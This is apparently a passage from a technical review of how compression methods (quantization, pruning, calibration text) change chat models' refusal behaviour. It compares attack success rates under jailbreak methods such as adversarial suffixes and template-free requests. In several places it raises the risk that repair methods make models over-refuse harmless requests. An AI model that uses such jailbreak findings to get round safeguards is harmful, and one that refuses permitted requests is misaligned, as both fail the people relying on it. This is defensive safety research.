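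Training on refusals could also make the quantized model decline harmless requests that contain alarming words. Chen and colleagues measured the quality of replies with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two sets of ordinary questions that are not designed to detect this problem.

The repair method in the same paper, Q-resafe, comes closer to training on refusals. For each calibration request it collects one reply from the original model, y⁺, and one from the quantized copy, y⁻. It then trains the copy to prefer the original's reply, with the loss

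−ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

where π is the probability that the copy now gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before the repair, β is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the original's reply becomes more likely and the copy's earlier reply less likely. When the request is harmful, the original's reply is almost always a refusal, so the copy learns from a refusal that nobody had to write.

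With the ten harmful examples, Q-resafe brought the attack success rate to 13.5% for 4-bit Llama and 10.4% for Gemma. With UltraChat, it reached 1.8% for Llama and 10.1% for Gemma. Llama recovered better on benign conversations, where few of the original model's replies can have been refusals. This is weak evidence against including harmful requests, because the amount of text probably differed between the two runs. But it suggests that pulling a model back towards the original on ordinary text can restore much of its refusal behaviour. Q-resafe does this with an extra round of training after quantization, rather than by adding refusal pairs to a calibration set.

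### Q-realign and the harmful side of a boundary

A model may also stop refusing harmful requests before anyone quantizes it. In *Q-realign*, Tan and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes an aligned chat model for a task on data that contains some malicious examples. A quantized model trained to imitate the fine-tuned one would have the same problem, whatever the calibration text, so Tan and colleagues use quantization to move the model back towards refusing.

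They built their method on OmniQuant, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2023. OmniQuant trains two kinds of settings. One is a scale and a shift for each input channel, which it applies to the activations and cancels in the weights:

XW + B = [(X − δ) / s] × [sW] + [B + δW]

Here X contains the activations, W the weights and B a constant added to the output, while s and δ are the trained scale and shift. The two sides are equal without rounding, but once values are rounded, s and δ affect which ones are represented most accurately, much as AWQ's channel scales do. The other trained settings are clipping limits for the weights. Both kinds of settings are usually trained to minimize the reconstruction error.

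Q-realign replaces this loss for some of the calibration samples. For each layer of the original aligned model, Tan and colleagues fitted a linear classifier that separates the activations of harmful inputs from those of benign ones. They used 500 inputs of each kind, a fifth of them held out for testing, and the classifiers were over 90% accurate in every layer. If v and b are a classifier's weights and constant, and ĥ is the quantized copy's activation, then v·ĥ + b is positive on the harmful side of the boundary and negative on the benign side. The loss for one sample is

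- ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² if the input is benign
- κ × ln(1 + exp(−(v·ĥ + b))) if the input is harmful

where h is the original activation and κ sets how strongly the second term counts. The benign term keeps ordinary behaviour in place. The harmful term is 2.13 (before multiplying by κ) for a sample at −2, well inside the benign region, 0.69 for one on the boundary and 0.13 for one at +2. Training therefore pushes hardest on the harmful requests that the model has come to treat like benign ones.

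This loss uses labels for the requests but no replies. The 150 harmful calibration samples come from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts, and Tan and colleagues list not needing safe replies as an advantage. With their method, a calibration set that contains no refusals can help restore refusals.

Tan and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions, mixed with increasing shares of malicious examples. They used a classifier to judge the model's replies to AdvBench requests. They also used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to measure how much accuracy the method lost. Their default setting uses 8 bits for weights and activations.

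| Malicious share of fine-tuning data | Harmful replies, fine-tuned | Harmful replies, after Q-realign | MMLU, fine-tuned | MMLU, after Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 7.9% | 48.0% | 47.2% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| 15% | 48.1% | 10.0% | 46.9% | 46.0% |
| 20% | 51.0% | 11.0% | 47.9% | 47.3% |

MMLU scores fell by 0.7 points on average, but the drop was larger for other models. Gemma2-9B lost 2.3 points while its harmful replies fell from 67.1% to 4.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.5 points while its harmful replies fell from 60.4% to 5.8%.

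The paper is unclear about whether the fine-tuned baseline was quantized. According to one passage, the comparison methods stayed in floating point, but according to another, the baseline went through post-training quantization. This probably matters little at 8 bits, because Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted by about one point at most, far less than the improvements in the table.

A larger concern is that the method works less well at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, harmful replies rose to 13.6% and MMLU fell to 45.4%, almost three points below the fine-tuned model. With both at 4 bits, harmful replies fell to 2.9%, but MMLU dropped to 28.4% and the replies became less coherent. Tan and colleagues call the low harmful score meaningless in that case. At 8 bits, rounding errors are small, so much of the useful shift probably comes from clipping, which can change a large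 weight by more than a rounding step.

Q-realign's results depended strongly on the mix of its calibration set, which is three-quarters harmful samples by default. When Tan and colleagues lowered that share to half, harmful replies rose from 8.7% to 15.8% and MMLU stayed at 47.7%. When they raised it to 100%, the benign term disappeared and the model stopped writing coherent text. These shares cannot be converted into a token share for GPTQ, because a harmful sample adds a term that moves activations in Q-realign and a term that penalizes moving them in GPTQ.

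Tan and colleagues did not test whether their quantized models refuse harmless requests. The 50 benign samples hold ordinary activations in place, but harmless questions that resemble harmful ones may have activations close to the boundary, and a method that pushes activations across it could push theirs across too.

### CAQ and the base model as a contrast

In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee and colleagues propose CAQ (Contrastive Alignment Quantization), which uses no safety data. It uses the base model, the version from before chat training, as an example of how the quantized copy should not behave.

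CAQ extends OSTQuant, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025 for models with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations. Activations are harder to quantize than weights because a few channels carry very large values and stretch the ladder for all the others. OSTQuant multiplies the weights by a trained matrix T and the activations by its inverse:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

The product stays the same until rounding. T combines scales with rotations, which mix channels so that an extreme value spreads over many of them. A rotation of LLaMA3.1-8B's 4,096 channels has about 8.4 million free parameters. Mixing channels lets a rotation change the accuracy along a combination of them, such as the refusal direction. AWQ's channel scales cannot do this. In their experiments, Wee and colleagues then round the transformed weights with GPTQ.

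The loss that trains T compares probabilities for the next token. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )

which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. OSTQuant reduces the divergence between the chat model and the copy on the tokens that the chat model considers most probable. CAQ keeps this term and subtracts another:

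L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_copy) on S_top − α × KL(p_base ‖ p_copy) on S_diff

S_top holds the 500 tokens most probable under the chat model, and S_diff holds the 500 tokens on which the chat model and the base model disagree most. The probabilities are rescaled to sum to one within each set. The weight α, unrelated to AWQ's exponent, is 0.75. The subtracted term pushes the copy away from the base model where chat training changed the predictions most.

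Wee and colleagues trained on 128 samples of WikiText-2, which is Wikipedia text with no chat turns or refusals. They measured perplexity on the same source, average accuracy across 11 ordinary tasks, and safety with SafetyBench.

| Model | SafetyBench, original | SafetyBench, OSTQuant | SafetyBench, CAQ | Perplexity, OSTQuant | Perplexity, CAQ | Accuracy, OSTQuant | Accuracy, CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
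| LLaMA3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 8.29 | 8.41 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 7.28 | 7.56 | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 8.18 | 8.23 | 67.0% | 66.4% |

On LLaMA3.1-8B, CAQ recovered about half of the safety score that OSTQuant had lost, with a small rise in perplexity. The other gains are small. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about ±0.9 points, and the 0.3-point gain on Qwen2-7B could easily be chance.

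The 2.6-point gain on LLaMA3.1-8B may also somewhat overstate CAQ's benefit. Wee and colleagues tried five values of α on that model, and the one they adopted had the highest SafetyBench score. The other four scored between 58.1 and 59.0, about one point above OSTQuant on average. The privacy and property category accounts for over 40% of the gain. CAQ raised its score from 50.0 to 58.4, slightly above the original model's 57.8. The score for illegal activities rose from 51.3 to 54.1.

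SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a model scores well by picking the safest answer, which requires some knowledge of what is dangerous or wrong. But a model can know that an act is illegal and still explain how to commit it. Wee and colleagues point out that SafetyBench scores correlate with safe behaviour in written replies. They also compared attack success rates on AdvBench, though only for Qwen2-7B, and report that CAQ did best on both measures. The evidence on actual refusals therefore comes from the model with the smallest SafetyBench gain.

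The loss also has a mathematical weakness, because it can fall as the copy moves away from the chat model. Wee and colleagues argue that, with α = 1 and all tokens included, it is lowest when the two match exactly, but a case with only two tokens contradicts this. Suppose the chat model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives 0.5 to each. The loss is −0.51 if the copy matches the chat model and −1.47 if the copy gives 0.99 and 0.01, and it keeps falling without limit as the second probability approaches zero.

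A small α limits the problem. At 0.1, the loss in this example is lowest when the copy gives the first token a probability of 0.944, so the copy can still lower its loss by exaggerating what chat training changed. Above 0.2, the loss has no minimum. In practice the copy can't exaggerate much, because training changes only T, not the underlying weights. But the variant of the loss that covered all tokens failed at α = 1, with a perplexity of about 69,000, while the filtered version stayed at 8.43.

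If chat training taught a model to decline certain requests, a loss that exaggerates the effect of that training could make the quantized copy decline more requests, including harmless ones. None of the measures Wee and colleagues used would reveal this over-refusal.

### Is the data at fault, or the objective?

Quantization might weaken refusals because the calibration text contains none, or because reconstruction error is the wrong thing to minimise. Adding refusal pairs addresses only the first cause. Wee and colleagues argue that the cause is the reconstruction loss, and they support this by training the same framework on the same WikiText samples with four different losses. The table gives the results for LLaMA3.1-8B.

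| Loss | Squared output error | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.437 | 8.37 | 62.2% | 57.2 |
| Divergence over all tokens | 0.449 | 8.28 | 62.3% | 58.0 |
| Divergence over the most probable tokens (OSTQuant) | 0.457 | 8.29 | 62.8% | 57.5 |
| CAQ | 0.456 | 8.41 | 62.7% | 60.1 |

The three losses that reward only closeness to the chat model gave nearly the same safety score, and the one with the lowest squared error gave the worst. CAQ scored higher on SafetyBench but no higher on MMLU, so its gain does not come from being better at multiple-choice questions in general. This is good evidence that changing the objective can change a safety score even when the calibration text stays the same.

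It does not rule out the text as a cause, because Wee and colleagues tested the three ordinary losses only with WikiText and left the effect of other calibration sets to future work. Besides having a new objective, CAQ uses the base model's token-by-token predictions, which indicate what chat training changed and which the other losses do not use.

The evidence that the data is to blame has the opposite gap. Yang and colleagues brought GPTQ copies closer to the original model by calibrating on question-answering text instead of WikiText, but they tested on unanswerable questions and did not try another objective. Chen and colleagues conclude from the AQLM results that the choice of dataset is pivotal, but those results depend on a loss that used the replies as training targets. The same ten harmful replies should have done little damage under a loss that trained the quantized model to imitate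 the original.

Chen and colleagues also provide a comparison that favours the training objective as the explanation. They trained 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat for two epochs on Alpaca, either to reproduce replies or to prefer the better reply in a pair. With QLoRA, which trains a small add-on to a quantized model, the attack success rate was 26.9% after training to reproduce replies and 2.4% after preference training. With LLM-QAT, which trains all the weights while quantizing them, the rates were 12.4% and 1.5%. The training examples also differed, since a preference pair includes a bad reply as well as a good one.

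The two explanations partly overlap. For GPTQ, including a refusal five times is identical to counting its error five times, so changing the data can have the same effect as changing the objective. But as with GPTQ, no text can make reconstruction error give extra weight to the refusal direction, or restore refusals to a fine-tuned model that has already lost them. An objective is limited too, because it acts only on the activations it receives. CAQ trained on encyclopedia articles, which did not include the tokens that open an assistant's reply to a harmful request, so any effect it had on refusals at those tokens was indirect.

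Separating the effect of the contrastive loss from that of the refusal pairs would take four copies of one model: the ordinary loss and the contrastive loss, each trained on WikiText alone and on WikiText with refusal pairs. The training would be quick, since Wee and colleagues report about 22 minutes for OSTQuant and 26 for CAQ on LLaMA2-7B with a single A100 graphics processor. If adding refusal pairs under the ordinary loss helped as much as the contrastive loss does, most users could keep their existing quantizer and change only the text. If the pairs helped only together with the contrastive loss, adding them to a GPTQ or AWQ calibration set would probably achieve little.

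## Pruning experiments that calibrate on harmful requests

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero and leaving the others at full precision. Common pruning methods use a calibration set to choose which weights to delete, so refusal pairs can be added to that set too. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned two chat models with a calibration set made entirely of refusal pairs, and separately with a set that contained none. Published tests of GPTQ and AWQ have apparently not made this comparison. However, calibration text affects a pruned model more than a quantized one.

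### How Wanda decides what to delete

Wanda, a pruning method that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each weight the score

|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where |Wᵢⱼ| is the size of the weight in row i and column j, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over all calibration tokens. In each row, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores, usually half of them. It does not retrain the model or adjust the weights that remain.

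The sum of squares is the same quantity that llama.cpp stores in an importance matrix. Wanda therefore gets no more information from the text than llama.cpp does, but it uses that information to delete weights instead of rounding them. If a row has four weights from the group in the first section, −0.30, 0.137, 0.22 and 0.45, and its inputs are uncorrelated and equally active on generic text, Wanda deletes 0.137 and 0.22. If the channel of the weight 0.22 is three times as active in refusals, that weight's score becomes 0.22 × √(1 + 8λ), where λ is the refusals' share of the calibration tokens. When λ is above 10.7%, the score passes 0.30, and Wanda keeps 0.22 and deletes −0.30 instead.

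| Treatment of the four weights | Squared error on generic text | Squared error on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 0.137 and 0.22 (λ below 10.7%) | 0.067 | 0.454 |
| Delete 0.137 and −0.30 (λ above 10.7%) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Round all four to 4 bits | at most 0.0025 | at most 0.0075 |

Changing the calibration text cuts the error on refusals by three quarters and raises the error on generic text by more than half. 4-bit rounding keeps both errors small whatever the calibration text, because it changes no weight by more than 0.025.

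In experiments on ordinary tasks, too, the choice of calibration text mattered more as pruning removed more weights. Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat with Wanda and measured its average accuracy on nine tasks. With half the weights deleted, the model scored 36.6% after calibration on C4 and 38.2% after calibration on the Pile, compared with 45.4% before pruning. With 70% deleted, the scores were 12.8% and 17.1%, although the model failed completely on some tasks. The 4-bit GPTQ copies that Williams and Aletras tested differed by only 0.2 points across five sources of calibration text.

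### Refusal pairs against ordinary instructions

Chhabra and Khalili tested only one pruning level, removing 50% of the weights from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They built their refusal pairs from AdvBench, following a recipe by Wei and colleagues. They set aside the first 100 of its 520 harmful requests for testing, gave the other 420 to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and kept only the requests it refused, along with its replies. For comparison, they used a version of Alpaca from which they had removed safety-related prompts by searching for sensitive phrases. By the measure used for GPTQ, refusal pairs make up 100% of the tokens in the first set and 0% in the second.

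Chhabra and Khalili attacked each pruned model in several ways. The plain test presents the request without the chat template. Another varies the sampling settings and collects five replies to each request, with and without the template. The last appends an adversarial suffix, a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. They optimised the suffixes on the unpruned models and reused the three best. The table gives attack success rates.

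| Attack | Llama-2, original | Llama-2, refusal pairs | Llama-2, Alpaca | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, refusal pairs | Llama-3, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no template | 16% | 17% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Varied sampling, with template | 0.6% | 0% | 2.2% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Varied sampling, no template | 27.0% | 26.0% | 31.6% | 4.6% | 7.6% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial suffix | 9% | 13% | 24% | 1% | 4% | 13% |

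The copy calibrated on refusal pairs did better in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The gap was widest for suffixes, where pruning with Alpaca raised the attack success rate by 15 points for Llama-2 and 12 for Llama-3, and calibrating on refusals avoided about three quarters of that increase. Calibrating on refusals did not make the models safer than they were before pruning, except by margins of about a point on Llama-2.

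With 100 requests, only the suffix gaps are large enough to be convincing. If the two Llama-2 copies gave different results on 18% of requests, the 11-point gap would have an interval of about ±8 points. The interval for Llama-3's 9-point gap also barely excludes zero. The plain requests, which are closest to what an ordinary user might type, show gaps of 0 and 3 points. Each recipe produced only one copy of each model, so some of the difference may come from the particular samples in the set.

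Chhabra and Khalili also pruned Llama-2 by weight size alone, which needs no calibration text. That copy complied with 60% of the plain requests and 35% of those with suffixes, far more than either Wanda copy. They left out Llama-3 because this kind of pruning damaged its general performance too much.

Average accuracy on five ordinary tasks was only slightly lower after calibration on refusal pairs than on Alpaca, at 59.5% versus 61.2% for the Llama-2 copies and 61.4% versus 61.7% for the Llama-3 copies. With refusal pairs, Llama-2's accuracy was 4.5 points lower on ARC, a set of school science questions, but 4 points higher on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks do not measure over-refusal, so a copy that also declined many harmless requests could have scored the same.

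### The refusal direction moved more in the safer copies

Chhabra and Khalili recomputed the refusal direction in every compressed model. A single direction still controlled refusal in each one, since removing it made the model comply with harmful requests and adding it made the model decline harmless ones. Pruning changed the direction far more than quantization did. The table gives the cosine similarity between each compressed model's refusal direction and the original model's.

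| Model | Wanda, refusal pairs | Wanda, Alpaca | 8-bit AWQ, Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.351 | 0.539 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.732 | 0.902 | 0.994 |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that a change in the refusal direction goes with a loss of safety, and that this explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones. The comparison between calibration sets contradicts them. In both models, the copy calibrated on refusals resisted attacks better, even though its refusal direction differed more from the original's.

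Part of the change in direction may come from how they selected it. Their procedure computes a candidate direction at each layer and each token position after the request, then picks the one that works best. In three of the four Wanda copies, it picked a different layer or position than in the original, so the cosine compares directions from different places in the model. The fourth, the Llama-3 copy calibrated on Alpaca, had the highest cosine. A low cosine may therefore mean only that a direction from another layer or position worked slightly better.

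They also proposed a repair that restores the original direction without changing the calibration text. In one layer of the pruned model, it strengthens the part of each output matrix that writes along the original refusal direction r:

W ← W + α r rᵀ W

with α set to 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the matrix. On the Llama-2 copy calibrated on Alpaca, this lowered the success rate of suffix attacks by 41%, from 24% to about 14%, nearly the 13% of the copy calibrated on refusals. On Llama-3 it lowered the rate only from 13% to about 11%, while calibration on refusals gave 4%.

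### Does the test favour refusal pairs?

The calibration and test requests do not overlap, but both come from AdvBench, whose requests resemble one another in style and subject. Wanda may have kept the weights that matter for this style of request and deleted some that matter for harmful requests phrased differently. A fair test would calibrate on AdvBench and measure refusals on another collection, such as SORRY-Bench or WildJailbreak. The Llama-3 copy improved even though its calibration set contained replies written by Llama-2. This shows that the replies need not come from the same model, but the requests still came from one benchmark.

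The comparison set also exaggerates the contrast. Most users calibrate on web text such as C4, which contains a few refusals and warnings, whereas the Alpaca set had its safety prompts deliberately removed. Chhabra and Khalili did not test a copy calibrated on C4. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a broad comparison of compression methods, did calibrate on C4 when pruning. Its safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal. After Wanda removed half the weights, Llama-3.1-8B scored 100.7% of its original and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 76.7%. By this measure, refusal pairs would have had nothing to repair in the Llama copy but plenty in the Qwen copy.

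Chhabra and Khalili's scoring is a further weakness. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 15 phrases, such as "I cannot", "As an AI" and "unethical", so a reply that calls a request unethical and then answers it counts as a refusal. Calibrating on refusals adds to the problem, because the calibration replies are full of these phrases. A pruned copy that kept the original model's usual wording would score better than one that declined just as often in new words. Some of the measured benefit may therefore come from keeping that wording rather than from refusing more often.

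Damage to a model also distorts measurements of attack success. Phrase matching counts meaningless text as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase, while a classifier that looks for harmful content would probably label the same text safe. The two methods can therefore show opposite trends in safety as a model deteriorates, which may have happened with Llama-2-7B-Chat pruned by weight size. Chhabra and Khalili, using phrase matching, counted far more successful attacks after this pruning. Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, used different prompts and a classifier, Llama Guard 2. They found that the share of safe replies rose from 69.6% to 75.3%, while the model's accuracy on RTE fell from 69.7% to 56.8%.

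### Pruning for the response to a safety prompt

Li and colleagues worked mainly with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their calibration text contains no refusals. It consists of 128 images of things such as guns, knives and blood, each with the request to describe the scene. They run every sample through the model with and without a safety prompt, an instruction to answer sensitive input with a fixed refusal. They then change Wanda's score to

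|Wᵢⱼ| × √max(Sⱼ, 0), with Sⱼ = ‖Aⱼ with the prompt‖² − ‖Aⱼ without it‖²

where Aⱼ holds the activations of channel j. If a channel does not become more active when the safety prompt is present, all its weights score zero and are the first to go, however large they are. The score therefore favours weights that respond to the instruction to refuse, and the method aims to make a safety prompt work better. Plain Wanda, by contrast, tries to keep whatever the calibration text uses.

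They tested with the safety prompt in place and averaged the share of safe replies over three sets of attacks. With half the weights deleted, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 99.2%, compared with 90.6% before pruning and 89.8% with ordinary Wanda. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B reached 83.5%, compared with 78.0% before pruning and 70.4% with ordinary Wanda. The test attacks came from different collections than the calibration images, which avoids the main weakness of the AdvBench experiment.

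A control experiment makes the gains harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues replaced the safety prompt in calibration with "You are a helpful assistant", the half-pruned models were at least as safe. LLaVA replied safely to 100.0% of one set of attacks with the general prompt and 89.2% with the safety prompt, but its accuracy on a test of reading text in images was 47.5% with the general prompt and 57.5% with the safety prompt. Li and colleagues attribute the general prompt's safety gains largely to lost ability. So the safety prompt's advantage at this level of pruning was that it preserved more of the model's skills.

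Li and colleagues varied the number of calibration samples from 2 to 512 on Qwen2-VL-7B. At both 20% and 50% sparsity, safety rose up to about 64 samples and then gradually declined. They suggest that large sets add noise or activate parts of the model that have little to do with safety. But averaging over more samples should reduce noise, so a real decline would mean that the score, even when measured precisely, does not pick out the weights that best preserve safety.

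The peak at 64 samples may also come from a single lucky draw. Li and colleagues repeated the pruning six times with 128 samples and found that safety varied modestly between runs at 20% sparsity but much more at 50%. They did not report such repeats at the other sizes. Their result is a reason not to assume that more calibration text is always better, but it does not establish 64 as the right number for any other method.

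They also compared two sources of calibration images, one from the same benchmark as the test and one more varied. The images from the test benchmark produced high safety scores on it, but the results depended strongly on the sparsity and on which samples were included. The more varied images gave steadier results. This supports the suspicion that calibrating on AdvBench refusals gives better results on AdvBench than it would on other benchmarks.

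The method worked less consistently on models that take only text. Li and colleagues tested two with 2,250 jailbreak prompts and no safety prompt. After pruning half the weights, Llama-2-7B-Chat's safe replies rose from 69.6% to 91.6%, while its scores fell by about 3 points on RTE and 4 on a set of science questions. Vicuna-7B had little tendency to refuse that pruning could protect or expose. Its safe replies rose from 5.4% to 6.3% without the safety prompt and fell from 13.0% to 8.2% with it.

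### Calibrating for truthfulness and reasoning

Similar experiments with other abilities have given mixed results. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether a pruned model's activations still distinguish true statements from false ones, a question similar to whether a refusal direction survives. They trained small classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how often these judged new statements correctly. They calibrated Wanda on either 128 samples of C4 or a mix of 64 from C4 and 64 based on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Because TruthfulQA items are short, they had GPT-4o expand each one in the style of C4.

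| Type of classifier | Original model | Wanda, C4 | Wanda, C4 and TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 82.2% | 55.2% | 54.3% |
| Difference of averages | 90.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Truth and polarity direction | 93.2% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

Pruning lowered scores by 8 to 27 points, and using truthful text for half the calibration set recovered almost none of that loss. The change in text also barely affected perplexity, which went from 11.97 to 12.06, compared with 8.28 before pruning. Fu and colleagues suggest that the weights Wanda keeps reflect syntax more than truthfulness. Their expanded truthful text may also have been so similar to C4 that it produced nearly the same activation sizes in each channel. Spreading the deletions unevenly across layers helped more than changing the text, raising the logistic-regression score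 from 77.8% to 80.8% with C4 alone. The mixed set did slightly improve the pruned models' own answers to TruthfulQA, but the truthful calibration text was made from those same questions.

Reasoning gave the largest improvement. von Rad and colleagues built a calibration set from equal parts of GSM8K, MATH (a harder set of mathematics problems) and ARC. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.9% on GSM8K when calibrated on C4 and 55% when calibrated on this set. The unpruned model scored 76.8%, so the change recovered nearly half the loss. Calibration on reasoning text also preserved the pruned models' scores on knowledge tests. Here too, calibration and test examples came partly from the same source, although the calibration examples were from the training portions.

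Bandari and colleagues found in 2024 that calibrating on a task's own data does not necessarily help with that task more than calibrating on pre-training text such as the Pile. The two results are compatible. Their Llama-2-7B-Chat model scored only 5.8% on GSM8K before pruning, so it had little mathematical ability for any calibration text to preserve, whereas Llama-3.1-8B had a great deal. Similarly, a chat model that declines nearly all harmful requests has more refusal behavior to preserve than a model such as Vicuna.

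The layout of the calibration examples also mattered. Bandari and colleagues compared sequences that held a single GSM8K question, with meaningless padding tokens filling the remaining length, to sequences packed with complete questions and answers. Packing raised average accuracy by 17.5 points. Refusal pairs are short, so the same problem can arise with them. A 100-token pair padded to 2,048 tokens is 95% padding, and unless the tool ignores those tokens, the calibration statistics would mostly describe padding.

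### Which results should carry over to quantization

How much calibration text can matter depends on how much error there is to redistribute. The table gives rough estimates of the average squared error as a share of the weights' variance, assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution and the quantizer rounds them in groups of 128 with no correction.

| Compression | Average squared error |
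|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 1% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 5% |
| Deleting the smaller half of the weights | 7% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 25% |

Deleting half the weights causes about seven times the squared error of 4-bit rounding, which makes the error itself about 2.7 times as large. Kaya found that shifts in refusal grow almost in proportion to the size of a given error. If that also held between pruning and rounding, the 9 to 11 points that refusal pairs saved under suffix attacks would shrink to 3 or 4 points at 4 bits, and the effect on plain requests would be too small to detect. This estimate is crude because pruning and rounding produce different patterns of error. Some AWQ and GPTQ copies in Kadadekar's audit lost far more refusals than the size of their errors would suggest.

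Wanda's results are most likely to carry over to llama.cpp's importance matrix, because refusal text should protect the same channels in both. But Kadadekar found that llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format hardly changed refusals, so there may be little to gain at 4 bits. Wanda's results are a weaker guide to AWQ, because its channel averages respond less to refusal text than the sums of squares that Wanda and the importance matrix use.

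SparseGPT, a pruning method from two of GPTQ's authors, is the better comparison for GPTQ. It uses the full Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion, and GPTQ makes similar corrections. Von Rad and colleagues also calibrated quantized models on the reasoning set and found no significant improvement in reasoning, even though the Llama model that gained so much from reasoning text appears to have been pruned with SparseGPT. Knowledge scores fell sharply, and one copy's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, dropped from 79.6% to 54.6%. The researchers conclude that quantization is much less sensitive to calibration text than pruning is. That fits the reasoning scores but not the 25-point loss on HellaSwag. This is the only direct comparison of the two kinds of compression on specialised text, and it suggests that a narrow calibration set can harm a quantized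 model without providing the benefit seen in pruning.

Chhabra and Khalili's results therefore suggest that refusal pairs, if they make any difference, should help a quantized copy more than text stripped of safety content does, but not by how much. Quantization hardly changes the refusal direction, so the rotation they found should not occur in quantized models. A benefit as large as the one they found is most likely at 2 or 3 bits, where rounding errors are as large as those from pruning. At those widths, however, there is also more damage for the generic text in the calibration set to prevent.

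## How many refusal examples are needed, and what they cost

Searches of arXiv, where most quantization research first appears, found no experiment that adds refusal pairs to a GPTQ or AWQ calibration set and then measures how often the quantized model refuses. Informal tests may exist on forums or company sites. Without a published test, the right number of pairs and the drawbacks of adding them are unknown.

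The closest experiments each differ from such a test in an important way. Chhabra and Khalili calibrated on refusal pairs, but for pruning. Yang and colleagues varied the share of selected examples in GPTQ's calibration set, but the examples were reading questions. *Q-realign* varied the share of harmful samples, but it trains its settings with a loss that pushes activations towards refusal. These results, arithmetic, and studies of ordinary calibration text give a rough idea of which numbers are worth trying.

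### From examples to tokens

If n refusal pairs of L tokens each replace part of a calibration set of T tokens, their token share is

λ = n × L / T

A pair made up of a one-sentence request and a short refusal takes roughly 80 tokens, including the chat template's markers. 128 such pairs fill 10,240 tokens, or 3.9% of the conventional 262,144-token calibration set. Replacing 25% of the set takes 65,536 tokens, or about 819 pairs. If the user adds pairs to the full set instead, they need about 1,092 to reach a 25% share.

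The same 128 pairs can have a large or a tiny share, because tools and studies use sets of very different sizes.

| Calibration set | Tokens | Share of 128 pairs | Pairs for a 5% share | Pairs for a 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ copies | 65,536 | 15.6% | 41 | 205 |
| Conventional set | 262,144 | 3.9% | 164 | 819 |
| llm-compressor's GPTQ example, at most | 1,048,576 | 1.0% | 655 | 3,277 |

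The length of the refusals matters as much as their number. Some chat models explain why they decline and offer an alternative. If each request and its refusal average 200 tokens together, 128 pairs fill 9.8% of the conventional calibration set, and 328 fill 25%.

### Padding, joining and opening tokens

These figures exclude the padding that many tools add to short sequences. If a user wants a quarter of the conventional set to be refusals and replaces 32 of its 128 sequences, the resulting share depends on how the user and the tool handle the short request-refusal pairs.

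| Treatment of the 32 sequences | Refusal pairs | Share of refusal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One pair in each, padded to 2,048 tokens, padding counted | 32 | 1.0% |
| One pair in each, padding ignored | 32 | 1.3% |
| 25 pairs joined in each | 800 | about 24.5% |

In the first row, padding makes up another 24% of the tokens, so the quantizer would fit its corrections to padding far more than to refusals.

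The shares that Yang and colleagues report also differ when counted in tokens, because they limited each example to 512 tokens. If their questions averaged 200 tokens and the general text filled all 512, borderline questions would have made up only 54% of the tokens in the set where they were 75% of the examples.

Joining pairs solves the padding problem but changes the activations. From the second pair on, the model reads each request after one or more refusals, which makes another refusal easier to predict than at the start of a conversation. The activations when it refuses may then differ from those in normal use. Placing harmless questions and their answers between the refusals would make the context less one-sided. A tool that processes one sequence at a time can avoid both problems by taking each pair at its own length.

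If only the opening tokens of a reply decide whether the model refuses, the relevant share is much smaller. Five opening tokens are 6.25% of an 80-token pair, so that is their maximum share of the set. If refusals make up 25% of the set, the opening tokens make up 1.6%.

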